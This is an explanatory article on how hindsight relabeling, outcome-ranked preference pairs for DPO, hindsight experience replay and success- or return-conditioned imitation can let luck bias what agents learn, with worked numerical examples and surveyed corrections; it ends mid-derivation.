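# Risks of training on preference pairs generated from hindsight relabeling

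## What hindsight preference data are and how a model learns from them

Hindsight preference data are AI training examples that developers build after an attempt has ended and they know its outcome. An example usually consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Either the mark or the better response itself depends on something learned only later, such as which answer proved correct or which run reached its goal. Developers like such data because attempts cost money, a learning agent often fails, and these data make use of failures that plain imitation of good examples discards. However, a result reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision, and sometimes facts that the agent could not have known.

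### One failed purchase and three uses for it

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained a language model to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store. One task was to buy a hair growth treatment in the color "3pc" for less than $40. The model searched, opened the page for a $15.99 three-piece ginger cream set, and reasoned that it could ignore the options because the set already had three pieces. It then clicked "buy now" and scored 0.5 out of 1 because it had not selected the "3pc" option.

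The *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action or word from what it has seen. It is usually a neural network, and here it is the language model. The *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, consisting of the instruction and then every action and every page the store returned. The *reward* is the attempt's score, which WebShop computes from how well the product's attributes and price match the request. *Decision-time information* is everything the agent could observe or infer when it acted. Just before the purchase, that included the product page and its list of options, but not the later score of 0.5.

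A developer can keep this trajectory and change its goal. The run is a poor answer to the request the model received but a good answer to a looser one, such as "buy a hair growth set for under 40 dollars". *Hindsight relabeling* is the general name for changing the goal, label or ranking attached to an attempt after seeing how it ended. When the goal is what changes, the task is to find a goal for which the attempt would have been optimal, as *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) describes. In robotics, the new goal is usually the place where the robot ended up, an idea known as hindsight experience replay. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to language agents by writing new instructions for their failed runs. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to identify, from video of a failed robot run, which instruction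 the run did satisfy.

The developer can also keep the original goal and rank the run against another attempt by result. Song and colleagues had their agent try each training instruction once, then compared its trajectory with an expert's. The trajectory with the higher final reward became the chosen response and the other the rejected response, and they dropped pairs with equal rewards. Two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and one marked rejected, form a *preference pair*. For the hair treatment, a suitable partner would be a run that clicks the "3pcs" option before buying and scores 1.0. The paper prints such a run, but as a sample of the agent's behavior after training. Training on these pairs raised average reward in WebShop from 63.1 to 67.4 on a scale of 100, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on simulated science tasks of kinds absent from training.

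A third use is to give a teacher model the answer and have it rewrite the failed step. Given the purchase that would have scored 1.0, the teacher replaces "buy now" with "click 3pcs". The new step becomes the chosen response and the old one the rejected response. The correct purchase is *privileged information*, which helps build the training signal but is not available to the trained model in use. *BOUND* (2026), a method for agents that search for evidence, builds corrective pairs whose two continuations share the same question, earlier actions and evidence. It filters out any pair whose text reveals the outcome of the run, future information or notes available only to the teacher.

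### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Most methods for learning from pairs rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

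Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

In the older way of training on human feedback, developers first fit a separate network that supplies r and then train the policy to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same aim: the policy π should earn a high expected score without straying far from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. A penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability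 distribution has moved from another, enforces the second half of that aim. A small β makes movement cheap. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for one pair, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, is

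loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Each training step pushes the probability of y⁺ up and the probability of y⁻ down, and pushes harder when the model has the two in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the relative change. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio still moves in the preferred direction.

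The loss does not account for the size of the reward or the reason one response was preferred. This omission may do little harm when a person compares two essays, but it matters a great deal when chance decides the label.

### A safe option and a gamble

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. The gamble's mean payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so an agent that wants a high average should leave it alone. Now a developer collects many attempts, pairs each gamble with a safe choice, and marks as chosen whichever paid more. Every label is truthful, and the gamble wins 60% of the pairs. (A pair of two gambles teaches nothing, since the chosen and the rejected action are identical.)

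Let f be the quantity inside σ when the gamble is y⁺. The average loss is then −0.6 log σ(f) − 0.4 log σ(−f), which is lowest where σ(f) = 0.6, or f = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Wills and colleagues state the general rule that the loss is lowest when f equals the log-odds of winning. f is also β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of gambling (the probability of the gamble divided by that of the safe option). At this minimum, the factor is therefore (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the value Song and colleagues used for WebShop, it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

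After training, a policy that gambled 10% of the time gambles 86.5% of the time, and its average payoff drops from −0.28 to −2.42. With β = 0.5, which the same researchers used for household tasks, the odds of gambling rise by a factor of only 2.25, and the policy gambles 20% of the time. A larger β therefore makes the shift toward gambling smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the developer had put the true mean payoffs into the objective that DPO starts from, β = 0.1 would have multiplied the odds of gambling by exp(−28), which is less than a trillionth.

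More pairs do not help, because they only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. If one option wins every time, the log-odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This can easily happen in real datasets, where a prompt may appear in only one pair. Luck then averages out only to the extent that the model treats similar prompts alike.

### How often, but not by how much

Pairs record how often an option wins but not by how much, so the labels would be the same if the gamble paid 200 instead of 2, which would make it an excellent choice, or if it lost 1,000 instead of 10. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a choice of this kind in a proof. The safe action pays 0, and the risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is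 9, yet in both cases the win ranks first, the safe result second and the loss last. No learner can tell from those rankings which case it is in. Labels that judge the decision would distinguish the two, because with a win of 9 the safe action would be labeled better even when the risky one happened to win.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training targets this win probability and recovers it whenever some set of scores can reproduce it. No such scores exist when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose three options each yield one of three equally likely rewards: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five comparisons out of nine.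 Wills and colleagues prove that a bigger model cannot fix this kind of mismatch, because the differences between scores must sum to zero around any cycle of three responses.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context and many options, Bradley–Terry fitting on uniformly drawn pairs ranks the options by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count, and not by expected utility. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training removes that information, however much it would help the few who need it. Luck can also be hidden context. If the random part of the payoff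 is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the two rankings agree. Two delivery routes exposed to the same kind of traffic delay would meet that condition. The gamble does not, because only one of its options involves luck.

### Learning from outcomes without learning luck

A model can still learn from outcomes if the developer records the payoff itself instead of which option won. The average over a hundred gambles will then land near −2.8, give or take about 0.6. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model that predicts utility by least squares converges on the expected value even when hidden context affects individual results. A developer who needs pairs can average before ranking. If the mean of five gambles is compared with the safe option, the gamble wins only when all five pay off, so its share of wins falls from 60% to about 8%.

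A November 2026 experiment by Shi, Zhang and colleagues separates the effect of the outcomes from the effect of the loss. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* starts with a small language model that predicted which of twelve possible events would result from a simulated robot push. Its estimates of the chance of a hazard, such as hitting a protected object, were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for layouts it had not seen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues then trained the model further on comparisons in which a simulated judge saw what had actually happened and picked whichever of two candidate events was closer to it.

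Although every comparison was truthful, Bradley–Terry training left 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability on events that never occurred in the simulation under the given conditions. An event wins a comparison when it is closer to the actual result than its rival, so an event that never happens can still win often. In one case the model predicted a hazard of 36.7% when the true figure was 20%. Training directly on the outcomes did not produce this shift, and neither did training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule. This is good evidence against the Bradley–Terry loss and in favor of outcomes as a source of learning, but it comes from one model and one simulated task, and the researchers did not test DPO with a reference model.

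### Two questions for any hindsight dataset

Would a model trained on the data learn the objective the developer intended? And did the agent have enough information when it acted to prefer the chosen option?

The ranked pair from the shopping task passes both tests. A fixed matching rule computes the score, so a higher reward means a better fit to the request, and the option the agent needed to click was on the page. The gamble fails the test of objective because the developer wants a high average, while training on the pairs teaches the model to win often. It also fails the test of knowledge in every pair where the gamble is the chosen response, because an agent that knew the odds would have had reason to decline and no way to know then that this particular gamble would win.

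A dataset can also have the right objective but prefer answers that depend on information the model won't have. Say an agent must fetch a key from one of two closed drawers, and a teacher model that has seen the key writes the preferred answer, which is to open the left drawer and take it. The rejected attempt opened the right drawer, found nothing, and went on to the left. The developer does want the key fetched in few steps, but nothing the agent saw indicated the left drawer. Over many such pairs, the key is on each side about equally often, so the model can't learn where to find it. But the preferred answers all go straight to one drawer and make no plan for finding it empty. A model can learn that habit, and without the teacher's view it will open the wrong drawer half the time. A filter that searches the text for leaked answers may well let the pair through, since an agent that was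 only guessing could also write "open the left drawer".

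## Robots that relabel a missed goal as the intended one

A robot arm that pushes a box to the wrong spot has still shown a way to get a box to that spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a training method. The method, known as HER, keeps the failed run, replaces the intended goal with a position the box reached, and trains the robot as if that had been the goal. HER uses no preference pairs, because the robot learns a numerical value for each action instead of a ranking of two responses. But the goal in the training data now depends on how the run went, which is enough for luck to distort what the robot learns.

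### Learning when almost every attempt fails

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions receive, and for many robot tasks the natural reward is all or nothing. An arm pushing a box to a target, for example, might receive −1 at every step while the box is away from the target and 0 once it is there. An untrained arm almost never gets the box to the target, so it receives −1 at nearly every step and the rewards don't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the shot except that it failed, while a person would also notice that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

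The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) uses a string of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and succeeds when the string matches a target. A 40-bit string has more than a trillion possible values, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with HER solved it for up to 50.

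A developer could instead reward the arm for progress, such as moving the box closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards of this kind on three tasks with a simulated arm, and the arm failed at all three, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, since a clumsy push could lead to a lower reward than doing nothing.

### From a stored run to a value estimate

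HER works with algorithms that estimate Q(s, a, g), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g. Later rewards count for less. In the 2017 experiments, each step of delay multiplied a reward by γ = 0.98.

For example, a robot might have to push a box along a row of numbered squares from square 0 to square 5. Each push moves the box one square. The robot pushes twice, and the run ends with the box on square 2. The robot stores both pushes in memory, each with its starting state, action, next state, goal and reward. Both rewards are −1 because the box never reached square 5. HER then stores a second copy of each push with square 2 as the goal and recomputes the rewards. The first push still earns −1, but the second now earns 0.

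Training draws random samples from this memory and moves each estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

where r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. From the relabeled copies, the robot learns that a push from square 1 is worth 0 when the goal is square 2, and that a push from square 0 is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. A robot that never arrives would collect −50 in the long run, so −1 is a good score. The run says little about square 5 directly. However, the goal is one of the network's inputs, so what the network learns about nearby squares can carry over to more distant ones.

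Swapping goals is justified because a goal influences which action the robot picks but not how the box moves in response. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different purpose.

Developers also have to choose the new goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the final state of the run and random states from later in the run, from anywhere in the run, and from all of training. Later states from the same run worked best, with four or eight relabeled copies for each original. With four copies, 80% of the training data carry a substituted goal. Beyond eight, performance fell because too few of the stored examples still had their original goals.

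With HER and the best settings, the simulated arm learned almost perfectly to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and place it in the air. Without HER, the same algorithm solved none of these tasks. HER helped even when the target was the same in every attempt. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy at first succeeded in two of five trials, because it had trained on exact box positions and the camera's estimates contained small errors. After retraining with random errors of about a centimeter added to the positions, it succeeded in all five. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to a simulated robotic hand that turns blocks, eggs and pens. The algorithm again did much better with HER, and often learned nothing without it.

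### When the label depends on luck

The argument that the box responds in the same way whatever the goal is true of each push. It doesn't follow that the relabeled data give the right frequencies. Take all the stored samples in which the robot took action a in state s and which now carry the label g. By Bayes' rule, they contain the next state s′ with frequency

P(s′ | s, a, label g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(label g | s, a, s′) / P(label g | s, a)

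The first factor on the right is the true chance of s′, which the value estimate should use, and the fraction is the distortion. If the developer fixes every goal in advance, the goal can't depend on what happens after the action, so the fraction equals 1. HER takes many of its labels from later states, so the fraction rises above 1 for next states that tend to lead to g and falls below 1 for those that don't. Statisticians call this survivorship bias because the data labeled with a goal contain too many of the runs that reached it.

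In a deterministic environment, an action taken in a given state can lead to only one s′, so the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and there is no distortion. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves the corresponding result for the whole algorithm. HER's updates are correct on average if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every target from every starting state. This covers many standard robot simulations and helps explain HER's good record there. The proof does not apply to stochastic environments, where the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes by chance.

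### A shortcut that usually fails

In a hypothetical example, a robot's shortest route crosses a slippery square. The robot gets permanently stuck there 75% of the time and otherwise reaches its goal. After 100 attempts, the memory holds 25 successful crossings and 75 failures. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) then replaces the goal in 80% of these transitions with the final state of the run each came from.

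This relabeling doesn't change the 25 passes, since those runs ended at the true goal. Of the 75 stops, 60 get the slippery square as their new goal and 15 keep the true one. The data labeled with the true goal therefore contain 25 passes and 15 stops, a success rate of 62.5%, when the real rate is 25%. Every record is accurate, as were the labels on the gamble in the previous section, but most of the failures now count as successes at reaching the slippery square.

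More crossings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Adding k relabeled copies of each original makes the odds of success appear k + 1 times as high. The true odds here are 1 to 3. With four copies they appear to be 5 to 3, the 62.5% above, and with eight copies 9 to 3, or 75%.

The error can change what the robot does. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, that each step of delay reduces the reward by 2%, and that a safe detour takes 40 steps longer than the shortcut. On a scale where a shortcut that always works is worth 1, the detour is worth 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, and the real shortcut is worth 0.25, so the robot should take the detour. HER estimates the detour's value correctly, because no chance is involved, but it estimates the shortcut's value as 0.625. The trained robot therefore takes the shortcut and gets stuck three times out of four.

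Blier and Ollivier construct a more extreme case by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. The action is nearly useless for reaching any particular goal, but each jump lands exactly on its relabeled goal. They prove that HER always overestimates the action, and in their experiment HER learned to choose it every time. In an environment with 100 states, goals drawn at random and four relabeled copies per jump, the true chance of landing on the goal is 1%, yet about 80% of the jumps labeled with any given goal reach it. The distortion is much larger than on the slippery square because each goal was rarely the original one, so most of the data about it come from jumps that happened to land there.

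HER's developers knew of the problem. Plappert and colleagues describe a similar action that takes the agent to a random state and ends the run, and they ask other researchers for an unbiased version of HER. They say they had not noticed the problem in practice, but their tasks used simulated arms and hands, where chance has little effect on the result of an action. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about a robot on a wet floor or among people.

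### Attempts to remove the bias

A correction follows from the distortion formula. If relabeling multiplies an outcome's frequency by some factor, training can weight each sample of that outcome by one divided by that factor, a technique known as importance sampling. In the shortcut example, passes get a weight of 0.4 and stops a weight of 2. The 25 passes then count as 10 and the 15 stops as 30, which restores the true success rate of 25%.

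*USHER* (2022), by Liam Schramm and colleagues, takes this approach. Its method is unbiased in the limit and is meant to keep HER's performance in deterministic settings. A real robot has to estimate the probabilities behind the weights. The weights can also make learning erratic, a concern that Plappert and colleagues had already raised about importance sampling. If HER relabeled 99% of the transitions instead of 80%, fewer than one of the 75 stops would keep the true goal on average, and each that did would need a hundred times the weight of a pass. Nearly half of samples of 100 crossings would contain no stop with the true goal, and in those samples the shortcut would look perfectly safe. The estimated success rate would be 20% in a sample with one such stop and 11% in a sample with two.

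Clipping (capping the weights) makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 1 and 80% relabeling, the stops count as 15 instead of 30, and the estimated success rate is 40%. That is still too high, but it is below the detour's 45%, so the robot would choose correctly. A biased estimate does no harm as long as the best action still ranks highest, which depends on how close the alternatives are.

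Blier and Ollivier avoid weights by splitting the update into two parts. The first gives credit for being in the current state, treated as a goal the agent has achieved. The second passes value back from the next state to the current one, using goals drawn independently of what happened. Since the goal no longer depends on the outcome, luck can't distort the frequencies. The estimates are unbiased even in stochastic environments, and the agent still learns something from every state it visits. However, the method has higher variance and is less efficient than HER in deterministic environments. Blier and Ollivier tested it on toy problems.

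Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, trace HER's bias to a different source. They object that relabeling assumes the robot would have taken the same action under the new goal, although its policy might have been very unlikely to do so. To counter this, they make rewards in relabeled data larger than rewards in original data. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, reaching for a target with an arm and flicking a spinner to a set position, and reversing the adjustment slowed it down.

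This is reasonable evidence that the adjustment helps in those tasks, but it doesn't address the effect of chance. Doubling the relabeled rewards in the shortcut example would raise the value of every success by the same factor, so the shortcut would still seem to be worth 62.5% of a certain arrival. Blier and Ollivier's proof also casts doubt on the diagnosis. A Q-value describes what follows if the robot takes an action, so it doesn't matter how likely the robot was to take it. ARCHER may just spread scarce rewards through the estimates faster. In some of Lanka and Wu's experiments, ordinary HER caught up after enough samples, which fits that reading.

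There is a similar dispute over bias-corrected HER (BHER). Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* that substituting goals changes the likelihood of the transitions and trajectories used in training, and that BHER corrects for this. A new goal does change how likely the policy is to produce a whole run. In a deterministic environment, however, it doesn't change where a given action leads, which is all a one-step update needs. BHER outperformed several other methods on robotics tasks, but such results can't show that it removes the error caused by chance unless the tasks involve chance. HER remains widely used, and *GCHR* (2025) still introduces it as a popular approach that may bring some bias into training.

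### What a reward for arriving leaves out

Relabeling can teach the wrong objective even when chance plays no part. In the 2017 experiments, a goal was a position for the box or puck, and a run succeeded if the object ended up within a set distance of it. The reward penalized time but not energy use, wear or anything else the arm did. If the arm knocks over a cup while pushing the box, the relabeled run still counts as a successful example of moving the box to where it ended up.

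Eysenbach and colleagues make this limitation precise by treating relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and infers which reward it would have served. They show that the best way to relabel a run is to draw its new task from the probabilities that inverse reinforcement learning assigns:

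P(task | run) ∝ P(task) · exp(R(run, task) − log Z(task))

R is the total reward the run would have earned on the task. Z is a normalizing term that is large for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and a run would earn 10 on the first, where log Z is 12, and 4 on the second, where log Z is 3. R − log Z is then −2 for the first task and 1 for the second, so the second is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be the new label, despite its lower reward. If developers left out log Z and picked the task with the highest reward, they would label most runs with the easiest task.

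Relabeling with the final state is a special case of this formula, in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that people seldom measure success this way. In six simulated goal-reaching tasks, their method learned at least as quickly as the alternatives. Final-state relabeling did well on some of the tasks but worse than relabeling with randomly chosen goals on others.

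The more general formula can account for side effects if the developer has included them in the rewards. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simulated robots that had to reach a target, avoid an obstacle and limit their energy use, each of which mattered more in some tasks than in others. Their algorithm compares a new run with earlier ones on a set of randomly drawn tasks and assigns it the task on which it ranks highest. A fast run that passes too close to the obstacle can then become an example for a task in which speed matters and the obstacle hardly does, instead of passing as a good example of careful movement. In some of their tests, this matched or beat other methods with a fifth as many interactions. But the method accounts only for side effects that someone thought to measure, so the developer would have to include the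 cup in the rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't remove the effect of luck either. The chance that the environment responded as it did doesn't depend on which task the run is labeled with, so it cancels out of the formula, and a lucky run gets the same label as a skilful one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabeling brings the data closer to an ideal collection of runs, in which runs with more reward are more common. Under the all-or-nothing reward, that collection contains only runs that reach their goals. No policy could produce such a collection for a robot that has to cross the slippery square.

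### Relabeling with written instructions

Robot developers now apply hindsight relabeling to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their goals are written instructions, so relabeling requires a description in words of what the robot did, not just the position it reached. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, by Iris Xu and colleagues, uses a separate model to write that description from the video.

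Xu and colleagues start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The robot attempts an instruction several times, and training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. When every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the robot learns nothing. Relabeling applies to any group whose average score is below 0.8, including those where every attempt failed. The method draws one of the failed runs at random, and the video model either writes an instruction that fits what the robot did or reports that the robot did nothing of interest. The model then scores every run in the group against any new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear.

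The researchers instructed a physical robot arm to "put the green container in the bowl". At first it always failed, often grabbing a roll of tape instead. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time when trained with relabeling and 22% when trained with GRPO alone. In simulation, relabeling matched GRPO's best results with about a fifth of the attempts. The content of the new instructions mattered. In a microwave-closing task, success fell from 94% to 0% when the researchers shuffled the instructions among groups of runs and changed nothing else. Random scores, which also break ties within a group, helped very little.

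The method corrects for the change of instruction. The robot chose its actions while following one instruction and now learns from them under another, so Xu and colleagues weight each action by how much more or less likely it is under the new instruction. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all the steps so far, but in long runs the product shrinks toward zero, and its median was about two trillionths. They use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This adds a small bias but keeps training stable. Neither version corrects for luck, because neither includes the probability that the action would have the result it did.

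Scoring the whole group gives some protection because it brings failures back into the data. Suppose all eight runs in a group toss the tape toward the bowl, each toss has a 25% chance of going in, and the run drawn for relabeling is one of the successes. If training used that run alone, tossing would appear to work every time. With all eight scored, the expected success rate is (1 + 7 × 0.25)/8, or about 34%. Since GRPO rewards runs only relative to the group's average, the lucky tosses also push the policy one way and the unlucky ones push it back by the same total amount. But the protection depends on what the other runs did. If seven of them left the tape alone and the run drawn for relabeling made a lucky toss, the toss would get all the credit because the group would contain no failed toss to count against it. The researchers varied the instructions, the positions of objects and the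 amount of randomness in the robot's movements, but they did not test a risky action against a reliable one.

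## Agents trained to imitate or credit the actions that preceded success

Goal relabeling uses a failed run by changing what counts as success. A developer can also keep the original goal, select the runs that achieved it, and train the agent to repeat its actions from those runs. This imitation needs no preference pairs or estimates of each action's value. Other methods also use the failed runs, and assign credit to each action based on the outcome.

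### What imitating successes teaches

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calls the imitation approach "success conditioning" and says it is now a core part of language-model training. Developers generate many answers, keep those with high rewards, and train the model further on them.

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s). By Bayes' rule, the share of its successful runs in which it took that action is

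P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

With enough data, an agent trained to imitate the actions that preceded success learns a reweighted version of the old policy. Its probability of taking each action is the old policy's probability multiplied by the action's chance of success, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent tries two actions 1,000 times each, and one succeeds 90% of the time while the other succeeds 60% of the time. The successful runs contain 900 examples of the better action and 600 of the worse one, so an agent trained to imitate these runs picks the better action only 60% of the time. Its success rate rises from 75% to 78%. An agent that compared the two success rates and always took the better action would reach 90%.

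In a one-step problem like this, the gain in success rate from a round of imitation equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their average, here 0.0225/0.75 = 0.03. The gain can't be negative, but it can be very small, such as when the old policy almost never took the good action. Raising the success rate further takes new data from the improved policy rather than more data from the old one. Each such round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so after twelve rounds the agent takes it more than 99% of the time.

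When agents are trained to imitate or credit the actions that preceded success, luck does no lasting harm, because an action that works 60% of the time gets exactly that much weight, whatever the reason it works. Luck becomes a problem when "success" means an unusually high payoff.

### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer, a 2021 model, learns to predict an agent's next action from what has happened so far and the *return*, the total reward still to come. To use it, a developer enters a high target return, and the model produces actions that tended to precede such returns in its training data. The identity above still applies, with "the return was 10" in place of "success".

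For example, an agent might choose between a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 5 otherwise, and a safe action that always pays 1. After 1,000 tries of each, about 100 runs have returned 10, all of them gambles. A policy with a target of 10 therefore always gambles, for an average of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. With a target of 1, it would always play safe and earn 1. The data also includes about 900 losing gambles, but they are labeled −5, so they don't affect what the policy does when the target is 10.

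Preference pairs would have correctly favored the safe action over this gamble, since the gamble loses to it in 90% of comparisons. Unlike high return targets, which favor gambles that occasionally win a lot, preference pairs favor gambles that win often, even if the losses are ruinous.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove when a policy of this kind can reliably deliver what the developer asks for. The label on a run must carry no information about how chance events turned out:

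P(next state | history, actions) = P(next state | history, actions, label)

Goal relabeling violates the same requirement in a stochastic environment. In the runs labeled 10, the gamble always wins, so the data misrepresent its odds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related proof that return-conditioned training finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behavior, and each return corresponds to a single best action.

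Paster and colleagues tested the problem on three tasks they built with random outcomes. In the simplest, the training data came from an agent choosing at random among two gambles and a safe action that always returned 1. Of the runs that returned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates those runs averages about −0.17, so even a target return of 1 doesn't produce safe behavior. The return-conditioned model's best average return with any target was −0.02.

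In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the same model won at most 57% of the time. Because the reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, lucky wins by poor play stayed among the training examples, which is the same weakness as in the 90% and 60% example. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames made no difference.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups. Its training favors groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes those that help predict how the environment will respond. For example, it should group all gambles together rather than separate out the winning ones, because membership in a group of winning gambles would reveal the result. ESPER then labels every run with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the example above, every gamble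 would be labeled −3.5 and every safe run 1, so the policy would play safe when the target is 1.

ESPER reached the maximum average of 1 on the gambling task and won 81% of its games of 2048, compared with 70% for a strong method that estimates action values. In Connect Four, it averaged 0.99 out of 1 against an opponent that sometimes left one column unguarded. The size of its gain over the return-conditioned model in that game is unclear, because the paper reports that model's best average as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text. These are good results on small tasks, but ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

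### When success at one task teaches another

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure with a different cause, in agents that learn many tasks at once by treating each run as a good example of whatever it achieved. Each round of this training averages the agent's policies for all the tasks it was attempting, then reweights the average by each action's chance of achieving the task in question. The averaging can lower performance, but the reweighting, which is the identity from above, never does.

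Suppose an agent faces two tasks equally often. Only action A can solve task 1. On task 2, A succeeds 30% of the time and action B succeeds 40% of the time, rates taken from one of the paper's experiments. The agent already makes the best choice on each task, using A for task 1 and B for task 2.

Averaged over both tasks, the agent takes A and B equally often. The runs that solved task 2 therefore contain A and B in a ratio of 3 to 4, and an agent that imitates them takes A 43% of the time. Its success rate on task 2 falls from 40% to about 36%. The next round's training data contain even more A, and over many rounds the agent comes to take A almost every time and its success rate falls to 30%. In the paper's own two-task example, one round lowers returns by about 13%.

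To undo the averaging, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy that imitates all the runs regardless of task. They divide the task-specific policy by this average policy and multiply the result by the agent's old policy for the task. In the example, the division gives 0.43/0.5 for A and 0.57/0.5 for B, a ratio of 3 to 4, which matches the true ratio of the success rates. Because of the multiplication by the old policy, an agent that always used B for task 2 would continue to do so. The formal guarantee also requires discarding runs collected under a very different policy, but the researchers found this unnecessary in practice.

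The correction improved the median result by only 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, but by 149% when the data contained mostly poor actions and by 62% when the goals covered a narrow range. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. A robot that spends most of its day on one job would produce far less uniform data.

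They also question whether every run should count as a success at something. In a small simulated corridor, an agent had to learn to go far left or far right. One version treated every position except the start as a success for one direction or the other. Another counted only the outermost positions as successes and labeled the rest as failures, which in effect discarded those examples. The failure labels hurt performance when data was scarce, because too few examples remained, but improved it when data was plentiful, because the remaining examples matched what the developer wanted. The labels thus reduced bias but increased variance.

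### Giving credit instead of copying

Dividing by the policy is also the central idea of *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019). The method measures how much more likely an action looks once the final result is known. If h(a | s, s′) is the probability that the agent took a in state s, given that it later reached s′, then

h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(reaching s′ | s, a) / P(reaching s′ | s)

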